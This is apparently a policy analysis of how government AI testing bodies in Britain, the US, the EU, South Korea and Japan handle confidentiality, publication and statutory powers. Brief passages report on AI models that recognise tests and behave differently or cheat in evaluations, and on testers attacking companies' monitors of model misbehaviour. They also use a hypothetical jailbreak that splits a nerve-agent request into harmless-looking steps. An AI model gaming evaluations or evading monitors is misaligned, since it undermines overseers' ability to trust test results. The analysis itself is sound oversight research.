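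The Trade Secrets Act also gives individual officials a reason for caution. It makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose trade secrets and some other business information without legal authority. The penalties are a fine, up to a year in prison and the loss of the employee's job, according to PolicyRisk's *§1905 Disclosure of Confidential Information Generally*. Prosecutions are rare, but withholding too much is still safer for an official than publishing too much, because it normally carries no personal risk.

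When someone requests information that a company has marked as confidential, the agency normally has to notify the company and consider its objections. If the agency still plans to disclose the information, the company can sue to stop it.

### The lawsuit over the White House framework

No American court appears to have ruled on CAISI's testing agreements. The closest case concerns the voluntary framework that agencies wrote under Executive Order 14409. On 7 August 2026 the non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework's text and legal basis and the names of participating companies. Its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) is addressed to two White House offices, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, but not to NIST, so the request was unlikely to reach CAISI's own files.

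Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. By then, neither the Treasury nor the bureau had acknowledged its request, according to *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (El-Mallawany, 2026). One White House office had asked Protect Democracy to resend the request because the office did not accept attachments.

The government responded quickly to the lawsuit, producing 132 pages of records in mid-September. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) described the framework as "very partly" revealed. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

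The refusal, dated 30 October, covered all 30 records that the government had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's list:

| Records | Main reasons for withholding |
|---|---|
| The framework, seven pages, dated 31 July | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal deliberation and legal advice |
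| Draft executive order, seven pages | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, 46 pages | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The government has a fairly strong case for withholding the messages. It said that the trusted partners came from confidential customer lists, which companies normally keep private. Withholding every word of the framework is harder to justify. The public text of the executive order already describes the main steps of the process, so the government could probably release at least a heading safely.

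The national security claim also conflicts with an earlier account. The exemption the government cited applies only to properly classified information, but El-Mallawany states that in August the White House reportedly acknowledged that the framework was not classified. The earlier remark may have been wrong, or officials may have classified the framework later, since a special procedure lets them classify a document after someone requests it. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons by 6 November.

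*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had also asked for the framework. In their letter, published as ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they argued that members of Congress needed to see it while writing their own rules for frontier AI. The documents in dispute mainly concern how the government runs its reviews. A request for the results of a particular review would probably meet even stronger resistance.

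### What each body could publish about a repaired flaw

Suppose testers examine an unreleased model in early March. The model refuses a direct request for help with a nerve agent, but helps in 12 of 20 attempts when the testers split the request into harmless-looking steps. The developer changes its filters, and the same method then works in only 1 of 20 attempts. The model goes on sale on 2 April.

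After the launch, a testing body could publish those numbers and state that the developer had changed its filters, without revealing the prompts or how the new filters work. The public would learn that the test took place, what the results were and what the developer did, while an attacker would gain little.

| Testing body | Could it publish the statement? | Who could object or intervene? |
|---|---|---|
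| AISI | Yes, unless its agreement or the duty of confidence prevents it | The developer; ministers |
| CAISI | Yes, if its agreement and the law on company information allow it | The developer; the Commerce Department; the White House |
| AI Office | Probably, without confidential details | The developer, including in the EU's courts |
| Korean institute | Probably, since it has decided to publish more results | The developer; the science ministry |
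| Japanese institute | The AI Promotion Act does not prevent it, but an agreement might | The developer; the ministries involved in the institute |

None of the five bodies appears to have a legal deadline for publishing such a result. Each could wait until the model was obsolete.

If AISI stayed silent, a journalist could send the Cabinet Office a freedom of information request on 2 April. AISI produced the numbers itself, so section 41 would be a weak basis for withholding them. The developer could argue that releasing them would drive away customers, but that argument would be weaker once the repair had succeeded. AISI would have a much better case for withholding the prompts under section 24. The journalist might get an answer by early May, or much later if officials needed more time to weigh the public interest or the case went to the Information Commissioner.

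If CAISI tested a model under a research agreement and its director protected the results, CAISI could refuse to release them to an American journalist for five years. If an intelligence agency tested the model under Executive Order 14409 and classified the results, they could stay secret for longer. CAISI could still choose to publish results that were protected but not classified, but its leaders would need the administration's support, as the reported pause on its model reports showed.

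The AI Office might never have run the test, because it is unclear whether the Office can demand an unreleased model. It would be more likely to learn about the flaw from the developer's report, due around the launch, and Article 78 would then limit what it could reveal. A journalist could request documents under the EU's general access law, but that law protects commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

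Information laws in South Korea and Japan protect business secrets, except when disclosure is necessary to protect people's lives or health. These exceptions would be most useful if the developer had not fixed a flaw found in testing. A working fix would remove most of the danger, and with it the most urgent reason to disclose the flaw against the company's wishes.

### Who chooses the words

When an institute publishes its own report, its testers choose what to emphasise, subject to their agreement with the developer and their superiors' approval. They can explain why a low score may not be reassuring, as AISI and its American counterpart did with o1. A developer may reasonably want to check a draft for trade secrets. If the developer can also change the conclusions, the report is partly its work, and readers should know that.

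A system card reaches users sooner because it usually comes out with the model. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra appeared two weeks before AISI's results. Publishing findings this way also avoids much of the argument over confidentiality, since a developer can publish its own secrets. But the developer decides what the card says, and it can mention a government test without giving the results, as OpenAI did with o1. A customer might take the mention as official approval, even if the tests had found serious weaknesses.

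A testing body could reduce this problem through its agreement with the developer. For example, the agreement could let the testers write the passage about their findings, require the developer to print it unchanged, and allow the testing body to publish it elsewhere. The developer could add a reply. Readers would then get the findings in the testers' own words on launch day, but the developer would have to accept these terms before the test.

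The accounts of repairs published in 2025 show how much governments rely on companies to explain what was fixed. NIST (2025) referred readers to the companies' blog posts for details of the improvements. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the AI Security Institute also welcomed the companies' accounts.

Testing bodies can regain control over what they publish by not naming the models. In May 2024 AISI published results on five models identified only by colours. Such a report can show that safeguards across the industry are weak without starting a dispute with one developer, but it cannot help a hospital decide which model to buy. Because only a few companies make frontier models, a release date or an unusual score may also be enough to identify one.

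In a private briefing, officials choose their wording, and legislators can ask about details that would be unsafe to publish. FOIA does not authorise American officials to withhold information from Congress, and congressional committees can receive classified briefings. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee can examine secret material, but it focuses mainly on the intelligence agencies, so it might not be able to examine all of AISI's testing. Select committees can take evidence in private, but ministers largely decide what officials may tell them.

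Confidential briefings to legislators work best for matters such as an unrepaired flaw in a water company's systems. They are a poor substitute for publishing ordinary results, because legislators who learn that a developer ignored a serious warning may be unable to tell voters or check the claim with outside experts. An official could also keep critics quiet by briefing them on information they would then have to keep secret.

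### What medicines regulators publish

Medicines regulators have long had to publish findings based on companies' confidential information. The European Medicines Agency removes commercially confidential passages from its assessment reports, then publishes them for both the medicines it recommends for approval and those it rejects. The reports explain the evidence, the main objections and the reasons for the decision. The agency also discloses when a company withdraws its application before a decision.

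In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the European Medicines Agency's decision to release much of a report on a clinical trial. The court rejected the idea that such reports are confidential by default, so a company has to explain how releasing particular passages would harm it. If AI testing bodies followed the same rule, a developer could object to the publication of its filter design without blocking the release of test scores in the same report.

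In 2015, researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) compared the agency's private letters rejecting medicines with the companies' public announcements, and found that the announcements left out most of the agency's concerns. The FDA began publishing such letters widely in 2025. Drug companies seeking approval are in a different position from AI developers writing system cards, but both have a commercial reason to describe a regulator's or tester's findings favourably.

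The comparison with medicines regulation is weaker in other respects too. A company needs approval to sell a medicine, so it has to supply the evidence and accept the regulator's publication rules. AISI and CAISI do not approve models, and a developer that dislikes their rules can refuse the test. Medicines regulators also have months to assess an application, whereas AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra. An approved medicine normally stays the same, while a developer may change a model's filters the day after a report comes out.

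Publishing details of AI tests is also riskier than publishing details of medicine trials. Publishing the questions can make an AI test useless, but a medicine's effect on patients doesn't depend on whether its trial design is secret. A record of how testers defeated a model's safeguards might give criminals a new way to attack people, which a trial report seldom does. AI developers rely more on secrecy than medicine companies, which can usually rely on patents after they disclose how a product works.

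In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rates the FDA's oversight of AI medical devices as strong on accountability, partly because the agency publishes summaries of its decisions and can order recalls. The FDA had authorised more than 1,250 of these devices by early 2025, and most were narrow systems whose performance the agency's reviewers could still assess. Rost argues that disclosure works less well for frontier models that recognise tests and change their behaviour, because even full access to the weights and training logs may not resolve the uncertainty this creates.

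That is a good reason not to treat a published score as proof of safety, but not a reason to withhold the score. Outside experts can look for signs that a model recognised a test only if the testers publish enough about what they did. Rost presents the pattern as a hypothesis based on one person's ratings of six cases, so it is not strong evidence that disclosure fails with frontier models.

Like medicines regulators, testing bodies could publish a standard report and remove confidential passages one by one. Each report could include the version tested, how long testers had access, the main results and the developer's response, with a reason for every omission. If developers agreed, AISI and CAISI could write this into their next agreements without a new law.

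## Should testing bodies have statutory powers?

The EU is the only one of the five jurisdictions where the office that tests models also uses compulsory powers against their developers. The bodies compare as follows on the four things an Act can provide:

| Body | Permanent existence and functions | Power to obtain models and information | Power to delay or stop a release | Rules on publication and secrecy |
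|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (Britain) | No Act | None | None | General law on confidence and freedom of information |
| CAISI (United States) | No Act of its own, though its parent, NIST, has one | None | None | General law on company information |
| AI Office (EU) | Created by a Commission decision, with its enforcement role set out in the AI Act | Yes for models on the market, disputed before release | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a launch needs no approval | Legal duty of confidentiality, no duty to publish evaluations |
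| Korean institute | In the AI Basic Act, but the minister only "may" operate it | None for the institute; the minister can demand data after suspecting a violation | None for the institute; the minister can order a company to stop a violation | Possible prison sentence for leaking company secrets |
| Japanese institute | No Act of its own, though its parent agency has one | None; companies must cooperate with the government but face no penalty | None | No specific rules in the AI Promotion Act |

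The British entries may soon change. On 19 October 2026 the government proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The aim, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, is to learn how AI-related security incidents happen and stop them happening again. A consultation and secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an Act, would follow.

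Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, criticises the clause and reads it much more broadly. On Smith's reading, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and impose sanctions if they refused. A developer could fall within the bill as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model. It is unclear whether Parliament has accepted the clause. Even if Smith is right, the clause seems to apply mainly to models that important services already use, so it might not help AISI to see a model before release.

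The case for a general power to test unreleased models rests on three premises:

1. Developers can refuse voluntary access, and sometimes do so when a test would matter.
2. A legal power would secure the access they refuse.
3. The extra access would reduce harm by enough to justify the cost.

### Do developers refuse when it matters?

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 from AISI shows that a developer can refuse testing. The number of refusals is a poor measure of the problem because some models are much more dangerous than others. Refusals look rare, since this was one model and AISI has tested more than 30, but Mythos 5.1 was a cybersecurity model with relaxed safeguards, the kind AISI would most want to test.

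Developers can also limit a test without refusing it, and because the access agreements are secret, nobody outside can count how often this happens.

Voluntary access can go further than an Act might. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors that frontier AI companies use to watch for bad behaviour by their own models. A law about testing models before release might not have covered those monitors. A legal power would therefore have to add to the present cooperation rather than replace it.

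### Would a legal power secure access?

The strength of a legal power to demand a model depends on the penalty for refusing, so the EU's large fines give it far more leverage than South Korea's small ones. But ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, obtained Mythos 5 by negotiation, so the EU's experience is not yet good evidence that statutory powers get testing bodies access to models.

The United States could enforce such a law most easily, because most leading developers are based there. AI Central, a newsletter, reports that the White House considered mandatory pre-release evaluation after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The executive order Trump signed in June ruled out making evaluation mandatory. The American government also needs a testing law less than others do, since it has shown it can take a model offline by other means.

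Britain has few frontier developers, so it would have to enforce a law mainly through access to its own market. A company could respond by launching later in Britain, or not at all. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, made this objection on the BBC on 6 December 2026. He warned that Britain might legislate and then find it had "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He also opposed legally requiring independent testing before release.

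A day earlier, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, argued that independent evaluation should become an established requirement. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that she compared such evaluation to safety assessment in aviation and medicine, and wanted the requirement to cover open-weight models too. She did not have to address the problem Reynolds raised of which country would enforce it.

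GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* provides the best evidence on late releases. It examines 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in Britain. GovAI tentatively names regulation as the main cause in 56 of 68 cases.

These figures support part of Reynolds's objection, because they suggest that companies do hold back products over regulation. But the main obstacle was data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Britain never had to wait for whichever model ranked highest on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while that model ranked first, although software developers there could use it immediately.

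GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had delayed any release, but this is only mildly reassuring because the data end three months before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. A compulsory test would also delay a release more directly than a privacy rule if the developer had to wait for the testers to finish.

Late access would harm security as well as commerce. Smith cites the example of researchers who used OpenAI's tools in October to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70% of websites use. British defenders who got such tools two weeks after everyone else would have two weeks less to find and repair flaws. A law could reduce this harm by letting vetted security teams use a model during testing, just as the American order gives trusted partners early access.

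The more serious weakness in Reynolds's argument is its assumption that Britain will keep its access if it does not legislate. Britain had no testing law in June 2026, when an American directive cut off Mythos 5 and Fable 5. GovAI concludes that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier for Europe than regulation. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament* (2026) reports that researchers gave MPs a similar warning in July. A British law could still make access worse, but access is not secure without one either.

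For Britain, then, a power would mainly secure tests of models that companies want to sell there, at the risk of some delay.

### Would better access reduce harm?

AISI's pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and companies have fixed at least some of them. But a company might not fix a flaw that AISI finds. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June 2026, recorded by Westminster Brief, a peer said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch. The peer said that some of these could have allowed users to extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless.

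The peer asked for a law that would let AISI delay or prevent a launch. The minister said that AISI had tested both models and that existing regulators were best placed to handle the risks, but did not confirm or deny what AISI had found. If the peer was right, AISI had the access it needed, but nobody in Britain could act on the result.

An example with invented figures illustrates the trade-off between delay and safety. Suppose a testing law delays ten models a year and each delay costs the country £20 million, for a total of £200 million a year. For every 20 models, the extra access reveals one serious flaw that voluntary testing would have missed, and developers repair half of these flaws before release. The law therefore leads to one extra repair every four years (10 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.25 a year). To break even, each repair has to prevent £800 million of harm on average.

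If the government could also delay a model's release until its developer had fixed the flaws, all of them would be fixed and the break-even figure would fall to £400 million, not counting the cost of the longer delays. Nobody has reliable estimates for these quantities. A single successful attack on a power grid could cost far more than £800 million, but whether a particular repair would have prevented one is hard to know.

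Open-weight models limit the benefit further. In July 2026 AISI reported that leading open models matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Delaying a closed model might keep a dangerous ability from attackers for only a few months. A testing law would achieve little unless defenders used that time to repair their systems.

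### What powers could cost the testers

The strongest objection to giving a testing body powers is that developers would tell it less. A company that volunteers an early and embarrassing result to AISI gets free expert help. If AISI could fine the company or block its product, the company's lawyers would want to read every message first. The minister in the Lords debate said that developers respected AISI and "that is why it has early access". Constantin cites a report in The Guardian that officials fear AISI could lose this access if a new regulator is created.

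No published evidence shows how large the effect would be. The EU's experience suggests it may be modest, since OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model shortly before the Commission's powers began. Developers may also cooperate partly to avoid a law, as Araujo and colleagues suspected in 2024. If so, Reynolds weakened AISI's position by publicly ruling out a law. An Act could protect some candour by letting officials issue an order only after a developer had refused testers' request or made a clearly inadequate offer.

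Britain had a good reason to begin testing without an Act, because legislation would have been too slow. In 2023 a government witness told MPs that passing a law took about a year on average, while the next set of models would arrive within six months, according to a UK Parliament transcript. But the same witness said that "every nation will eventually have to legislate". Three years have now passed, so the time it takes to pass an Act no longer explains why Britain does not have one.

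Statutory powers would also slow the tests. An official who compels a company to act has to give reasons, let the company respond and prepare for a court challenge. These steps could not all fit into a four-day test. This is another reason to use compulsion only when voluntary cooperation fails, and to settle the standard terms of access in advance so that companies cannot argue about them before each launch.

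Statutory powers could hurt recruitment if they turned research jobs into enforcement jobs. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tells applicants that it can "operate like a startup" within government, and it has hired more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it pays less than private companies. However, AISI also advertises "priority access to top models" as a reason to join, and a legal right of access could help it keep offering this if companies withheld more models. An Act could also relax the limits on pay, as H.R. 9363 would for a small number of experts at CAISI.

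A further objection to statutory powers is that AI testing is immature. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, Andrew Strait, then an associate director at the institute, said policymakers should be wary of basing decisions on evaluations alone. Developers could also manipulate results, for instance by training a model to do well on a known test.

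Poor test methods are a good argument against a law that lets a model go on sale only if it passes a fixed test, but a much weaker argument against a power to obtain models and records. The methods are poor partly because testers lack access. Testers who suspect that a model is hiding an ability need its written reasoning, earlier versions and training history to investigate, and a developer can currently refuse to provide them.

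A law on AI can go out of date quickly. The EU amended its AI Act days before the Commission's main powers over general-purpose models took effect. Thresholds based on computing power, which the EU and South Korea both use, are especially likely to become outdated. Legislators usually deal with this by setting out the main duties in an Act and leaving thresholds and test methods to ministers or an expert body, who can update them without a new Act.

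Flexibility also weakens democratic control, however. Smith complains that the British clause would give ministers "very broad discretion" and that Parliament had only one real chance to scrutinise it. Parliament could avoid much of this problem by delegating less. It could decide itself which risks justify a test and how long a test may delay a release, and let experts decide which models to test and how.

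### Should the tester also be the regulator?

If an Act creates powers, giving them to the testing body avoids a gap between the people who understand a danger and the people who can respond to it. Rost argues that oversight assumes overseers can independently evaluate what they oversee. A regulator without AISI's staff would struggle to do so, and would also have to find money and specialists. Computer Weekly reported that in 2024 a select committee was already worried that British regulators lacked the resources to challenge developers.

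Rost also uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's test of accountability, which requires that someone be able to see what an organisation does, make it justify itself before a competent body, and impose consequences if the justification is inadequate. The US Food and Drug Administration does all three for AI medical devices. AISI sees part of what developers do but cannot make them explain themselves or impose consequences. Bovens's conditions allow different organisations to share these roles, but the information has to reach whoever imposes the consequences.

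American aviation shows why governments separate the roles. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration set up a scheme for pilots and air traffic controllers to report safety problems, including their own mistakes. Many hesitated to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 NASA, which does not regulate them, has run the scheme and removed identifying details before sharing the lessons. Frontier AI has too few developers for anonymity to work as well, but they would be reluctant to report problems for a similar reason.

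A body that both tests and approves models may also find it hard to admit mistakes, since a flaw it discovered after approving a model would cast doubt on its own decision.

Governments have divided these roles differently. In South Korea, the minister holds the powers and the institute drafts technical guidance. The American government directive that took Fable 5 offline did not come from CAISI, and a peer in the Lords debate said Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply. That speed suggests that an order to stop a model need not come from its testers if the officials who issue it have good information. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* also supports keeping any British regulator separate from AISI.

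Separating testing from enforcement would not fully address the fear reported by The Guardian, because developers might still retaliate against AISI for powers that another body held. But it would let AISI promise not to use an early conversation as evidence for a fine. The case for separation is stronger in Britain, where testers depend on the goodwill of foreign companies, than in the EU, where the AI Office already has powers and less informal access to lose.

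### Three British proposals

Three organisations have proposed different arrangements for Britain. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, which appears to date from 2025, would turn AISI into the regulator. ControlAI, a campaign group concerned about human extinction, wants three kinds of licence:

- a training licence for developers of models that use more than 10²⁵ computing operations;
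- a compute licence for data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second;
- an application licence for companies that build on a licensed model, granted automatically if they do not significantly increase its capabilities.

A board would set the thresholds and could order a model to be shut down. The regulator could also ban certain abilities outright, including the ability to improve other AI systems.

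The compute licence would cover many organisations besides frontier developers. A data centre at the threshold of 10¹⁷ operations per second would need 10⁸ seconds, or more than three years, to perform 10²⁵ operations. About a hundred Nvidia H100 chips, launched in 2022, can reach that speed, so many universities and ordinary companies would need a licence. AISI would have to process their applications with staff it recruited to do research. The ban on AI improving AI would also prohibit much of what leading developers do now.

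Licensing seemed less radical in 2023, when, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models. ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* has since gone further. It would prohibit developing or using superintelligence and create monitoring powers to enforce the ban. A right to test finished models would not be enough to enforce it, because officials would have to intervene before a developer had built a superintelligent model.

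In its latest proposal, made on 13 July 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when it found harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The group praised AISI's technical ability but said its work was "disconnected from regulatory action". This criticism fits the peer's account of Fable 5 better than it fits Mythos 5.1, where the problem was getting access to the model at all.

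The Ada Lovelace Institute's position is compatible with its earlier warning about relying on evaluations, because a regulator that can set conditions does not have to treat a test score as a pass or fail. If the evidence were mixed, for example, the regulator could let hospitals and security firms use a model first and require close monitoring before a wider release.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), written with academics from Oxford and Cambridge, makes the most cautious proposal. It recommends an Act that would make AISI an independent technical body but not a regulator. The Act would give developers binding duties based on their existing commitments and leave the details to later rules. Existing regulators would do most of the enforcement, and a new regulator might follow. Until the existing regulators' roles were clear, ministers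 could impose penalties based on AISI's evidence, with safeguards against political misuse.

| | ControlAI | Ada Lovelace Institute | Tony Blair Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces | AISI | A dedicated regulator | Existing regulators, with interim powers for ministers |
| Main power before release | Licences for training | Compelled access and release conditions | Binding duties, detailed in later rules |
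| Stopping a model | Shutdown orders | Intervention when the regulator finds harm | Possible in principle, but hard for Britain to do alone |

The Tony Blair Institute consulted people from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, though it notes that contributors did not necessarily endorse every point. Its warnings about enforcement have held up well. It said that fines often have little effect, that restricting a model only in Britain does little for safety, and that other countries might copy a British demand for deep access.

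It also proposed that Britain should not repeat tests already done by certain partner countries. This would spare developers some work, but it has become harder to justify since the United States began to classify parts of its testing, because British officials would have to accept results from tests whose methods they might not be able to read.

Other parts of the argument are now weaker. In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute judged that frontier models posed too little cyber and biological risk to justify restrictive rules yet. Two OpenAI models have since broken into AISI's hardest test network in every completed attempt. The Tony Blair Institute does not appear to have published a newer position on AISI's powers, but by its own reasoning, a change this large is a reason to move to the next stage. A natural step would be to give a body outside AISI the power to compel access when a developer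 refuses. This is close to the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal and would need far less administration than ControlAI's licences.

### Independence, permanence and secrecy

An Act could improve a testing body without giving it any powers. It could let the body choose its own tests, publish without a minister's approval and keep its director for a fixed term. The Tony Blair Institute cites the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patients' data in England and is independent by law but has no regulatory powers. By contrast, the institute says, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation became less effective because the government never made it independent as planned.

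Ministers can still influence a legally independent testing body through appointments and funding. Metreweli put AISI's funding at £80 million a year, compared with more than £2 trillion of annual spending on AI worldwide. A multi-year budget or an industry levy would protect a testing body more than a declaration of independence alone.

Permanent legal status can also make a testing body less flexible. AISI changed its focus, moved department and rebuilt its cyber tests without asking Parliament. If an Act listed its functions too precisely, AISI might have to keep studying outdated risks. An Act could instead set a broad purpose and require a review every few years, without closing the body automatically if Parliament failed to renew it.

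An Act could set disclosure rules that hold AISI to its original aim of public accountability. In AISI's founding paper, the UK government said that governments had a key role in providing "publicly accountable evaluations". Parliament could require AISI to name each tested model within, say, 30 days of its release, give the main results and record any refusal of access. AISI could apply to delay publishing dangerous details, but would have to explain why. The Tony Blair Institute supports a more limited duty to share relevant findings with regulators and the public while respecting trade secrets, and wants AISI to publish how it spends its money.

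But a statute could easily increase secrecy. Companies that have to hand over models will demand strong confidentiality protections, and legislators often agree. H.R. 9363 would let a company veto the publication of its information. In Britain, section 44 of the Freedom of Information Act exempts anything that another Act forbids officials to disclose, with no public interest test. At present, if someone requests a success rate that AISI measured, officials usually have to weigh the public interest before withholding it. If a new Act required AISI to keep everything it learned from testing confidential, officials could withhold the figure without weighing the public interest.

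The wording of any secrecy clause therefore matters as much as the decision to legislate. The clause could cover model weights, source code, test questions and working attacks, but leave AISI free to publish the name of the model, the length of the test and the overall results. It could also stop applying to details once they are no longer dangerous. Without such limits, Parliament could give AISI a right to see every frontier model and leave the public knowing less about those models than it does now.
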